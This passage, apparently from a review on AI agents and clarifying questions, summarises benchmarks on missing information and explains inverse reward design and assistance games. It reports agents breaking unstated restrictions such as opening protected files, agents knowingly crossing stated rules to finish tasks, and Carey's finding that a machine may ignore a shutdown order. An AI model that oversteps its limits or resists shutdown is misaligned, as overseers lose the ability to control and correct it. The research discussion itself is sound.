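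The calculation assumes that the answer will show which reading is correct. If the agent's question is so unclear that half the answers are useless, asking about the appointments has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is worse than the 1.5 from guessing. The agent's probabilities also have to be right. An agent that is 95% sure of a reading when it should be 70% sure calculates an expected loss from guessing of only 0.25, so it doesn't ask.

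In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model asks fewer questions when the user is less willing to be interrupted. They removed information from the instructions for multi-step tasks and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask a simulated user for it. When they told the model that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask raised the average share of each task's goals that the model met by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. With the executive, the model therefore got about two-thirds of the benefit from less than half as many questions, a trade-off that a real executive might prefer.

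### How long a question stays useful

An agent that works for hours can ask at any point, but the answer is worth less after it has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit. If *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's work up to time *t* that depends on the missing information, then

value of the answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

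In the appointments example, an answer is worth 1.5 at the start. Once 40% of the work depends on the guess, an answer is worth at most 0.9, too little to justify asking the question. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work, so it overstates the loss for appointments that are easy to move.

Gulati and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing information themselves at set points in a run. In one set of tool-using tasks, they recorded how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

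| What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input, such as which file to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

An agent can search for the right file, but misunderstanding the goal spoils nearly all its later work. Clarifying a restriction can help even late in a run. In software repair, learning about a restriction after 90% of the run gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without the clarification. This contradicts the statement in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

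Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions per model in which asking questions was optional. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Finding the missing fact

A system also has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates this skill with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has left. The model has to pick the question about how many eggs she started with from a list. Li and colleagues distinguish missing facts from ambiguous wording, which the reader has to resolve earlier, while turning the words into a formal problem. Janet's problem has only one sensible reading, but the resulting equation has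 two unknowns.

OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of school mathematics problems stated in words, but on only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems about stacking blocks. The logic scores barely changed when the test was limited to problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, which suggests that a model can be able to use a fact without noticing when it is missing.

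Li and colleagues also ran a simple program that searches through chains of up to ten steps. It found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. So a finite algorithm can usually find a missing fact, at least when somebody has already written the problem as variables and rules, which ordinary requests don't come with. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

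### When the details arrive one at a time

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user give the model one piece per turn until it had them all. The experiment covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic.

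Models scored 39% lower on average when they got an instruction one piece at a time than when they got it all at once. Splitting the instruction doesn't explain the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got the same pieces together in a list. GPT-4.1, for example, got 93% of the database queries right with the original instruction, 87% with the list and 46% with one piece at a time.

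Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times to separate two possible causes. They defined a model's *aptitude* as its score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and its *unreliability* as the difference between that score and its score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but they often guessed the missing details, gave a complete answer too early and kept relying on it after new details contradicted it.

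On four of the tasks, restating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored with the original instruction. A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start again with all the requirements in one message. The simulated user revealed details in a rather artificial way, but scores dropped even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

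### Agents that run for a long time

A mistaken assumption matters more when a system acts on it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of software faults and tested how well models noticed the gap, asked a useful question and used the answer. Models performed up to 74% better with interaction than without it. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Later researchers avoided this collection because leading models had memorised many of its problems, and a model that remembers a repair may not need the missing details.

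The 2026 benchmarks use longer tasks and newer models. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tool-using tasks and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. It solved all of them with full instructions, 47% with information removed, and 78% when it could ask for the missing information. The first two figures partly reflect how the tasks were chosen, because Pu and colleagues kept only originals that the model could do, and agents had always failed in trials on half of the incomplete versions. The rise from 47% to 78% is more informative because it shows that the model often asked for what it needed.

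Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to find. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five, and most come to light only after the agent has started work. One database task refers to "quick pit stops", for instance, without saying how quick. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions aimed at a real gap. To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues score their questions with

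2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of questions that are relevant and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
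| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

Success drops steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13% of the time. Asking everything at the start also works poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps when it had just the written database task, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent therefore often has to do some work before it knows what to ask, although Gulati and colleagues' results show that it has to ask before doing much.

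*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of different gaps in instructions. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with a vague or missing goal, context or restriction. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and broke none of the original restrictions.

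| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restriction missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The 12.5% figure understates what the agents could do, because nobody answered their questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised it to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, answers would have raised success only to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked what they weren't allowed to do. It would be unfair to call this disobedience, since nobody had told them the rules. But users get little warning that they left something out, because the agent finishes the task as often as usual and they may not find out that it opened a protected file.

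Success with complete instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates on the complete tasks but the lowest average success rates on the incomplete ones. How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a web browser. Another language model played 44 users and rephrased 74 tasks in their words, sometimes omitting or adding requirements. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the rephrased tasks. It was lowest for simulated older adults, at 0.402. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Neither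 showing Astra the user's profile nor forcing it to ask a question was enough to recover the loss.

Some of that loss comes from the scoring. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to, for example before sending an offer, and the original test counted this as a failure. The scoring also often makes the opposite error, counting a task as complete when the user is not fully satisfied. Simulated users gave the top satisfaction rating to only 62.7% of their fully completed tasks, compared with 84.1% for the original requests.

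An agent can also reach the correct result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) describes a review of 78 runs in which agents had picked the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the request could still be read in at least two ways when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer that resolved the ambiguity in only three runs. A benchmark that checks only the final choice would give all 78 runs full marks.

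Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions, and it got better at asking and at finishing tasks, including in a domain it had not been trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Both results suggest that current systems ask badly because developers have mostly rewarded them for finishing tasks. The results are weaker evidence about real users, since simulated users never get annoyed or change their minds.

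### Treating the goal itself as unknown

The rule for asking works when the agent already has a list of the possible readings. A more general approach treats the stated goal as only a clue to the intended one. In the method developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the machine estimates which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write the stated reward, given the environment in which the designer tested it.

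Let *s* be the stated reward, *r* a possible true reward and *M* the test environment. Bayes' rule gives

P(*r* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*s* | *r*, *M*) × P(*r*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in testing:

P(*s* | *r*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *V*(*s*, *r*, *M*)).

*V* is how well a machine that follows *s* in the test environment performs, as measured by *r*. A higher β means the designer is better at choosing.

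Suppose a hospital's delivery robot loses 1 point for every metre it travels. In a new building, the shortest route crosses an isolation ward, and going round adds 3 metres. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that crossing the ward does harm worth 20 points. If the designer tested the robot in a building with no isolation ward, the stated reward would have worked equally well there whether or not crossing one does harm, so the probability stays at 0.2. The expected harm from crossing is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, which is more than the 3 points saved, so the robot goes round.

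Now suppose the test building had the same ward and detour. A designer who cared about the ward would probably have added a rule against crossing it. If that was the only alternative reward and β is 0.2, the probability of harm falls to about 0.012. The expected harm is 0.25, so the robot takes the short route. A robot that took the stated reward literally would cross the ward in both cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier described *assistance games* in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. Both try to maximise the expected value of

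Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ),

where *x*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, *h*ₜ is the person's action, *a*ₜ is the machine's action and γ gives later rewards less weight. The hidden variable θ stands for what the person wants. The machine starts with a prior over θ and learns from what the person does:

P(θ | *h*) ∝ P(*h* | θ) × P(θ).

Take the manager who wants last year's files cleared out. The agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that she wants them archived, and then sees her copy a file to the archive. Suppose it expects this from 60% of people who want to archive their files and 10% of people who want to delete them. The probability that she wants an archive rises to

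0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

Asking is one of the machine's possible actions in such a game. If either mistake has a loss of 5 and a question has a loss of 1, the machine should still ask, because guessing now has an expected loss of 0.28 × 5 = 1.4.

Both methods fail if the machine has the wrong model of the person. Suppose the manager copies a few files before every deletion, just in case. Her copying is then no evidence of what she wants. But the agent still multiplies its odds in favour of archiving by six for each independent copy, and after three copies it puts the probability of archiving at 0.989. The expected loss from guessing appears to be only 0.05, so the agent stops asking, although the true probability is still 0.3. Similarly, if the delivery robot's possible rewards mention only distance and floor type, it can't account for the harm of crossing an isolation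 ward, and it treats the ward as an ordinary corridor.

More observation may not correct a machine's model of what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. A manager who copies files might want to keep them, or might be trying to delete them and doing it badly. Ryan Carey showed the same year that a machine in an assistance game may ignore an order to shut down if its model contains certain errors.

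These are good reasons not to rely on either method alone, but they don't favour taking instructions literally. A robot that treats its stated reward as complete is also using a model of its designer, in which the designer thought of everything. Designers can give the machine a wider range of possible goals, check whether it predicts people's choices, and provide an off switch that works whether or not the machine's model is right.

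### Knowing a limit and respecting it

An agent can exceed its authority because it doesn't know the limits or because it knows them and crosses them anyway. Asking better questions and inferring goals more accurately can help only in the first case. Not knowing the limits was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' tests, where agents nearly always kept to the restrictions when the instructions stated them all.

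Developers can check whether an agent is unsure of a rule or disregards it by stating the rule plainly, confirming that the agent can repeat it, and then giving the agent a task that would go faster if it broke the rule. If the agent still opens a file it was told not to open, asking a question would not have helped, because it already knew the rule. Its training gave too much weight to finishing the task compared with obeying the rule, so developers need to change the training or block access to the file. Blocking access works whether or not the agent understands the rule, but only for files that someone has thought to protect.
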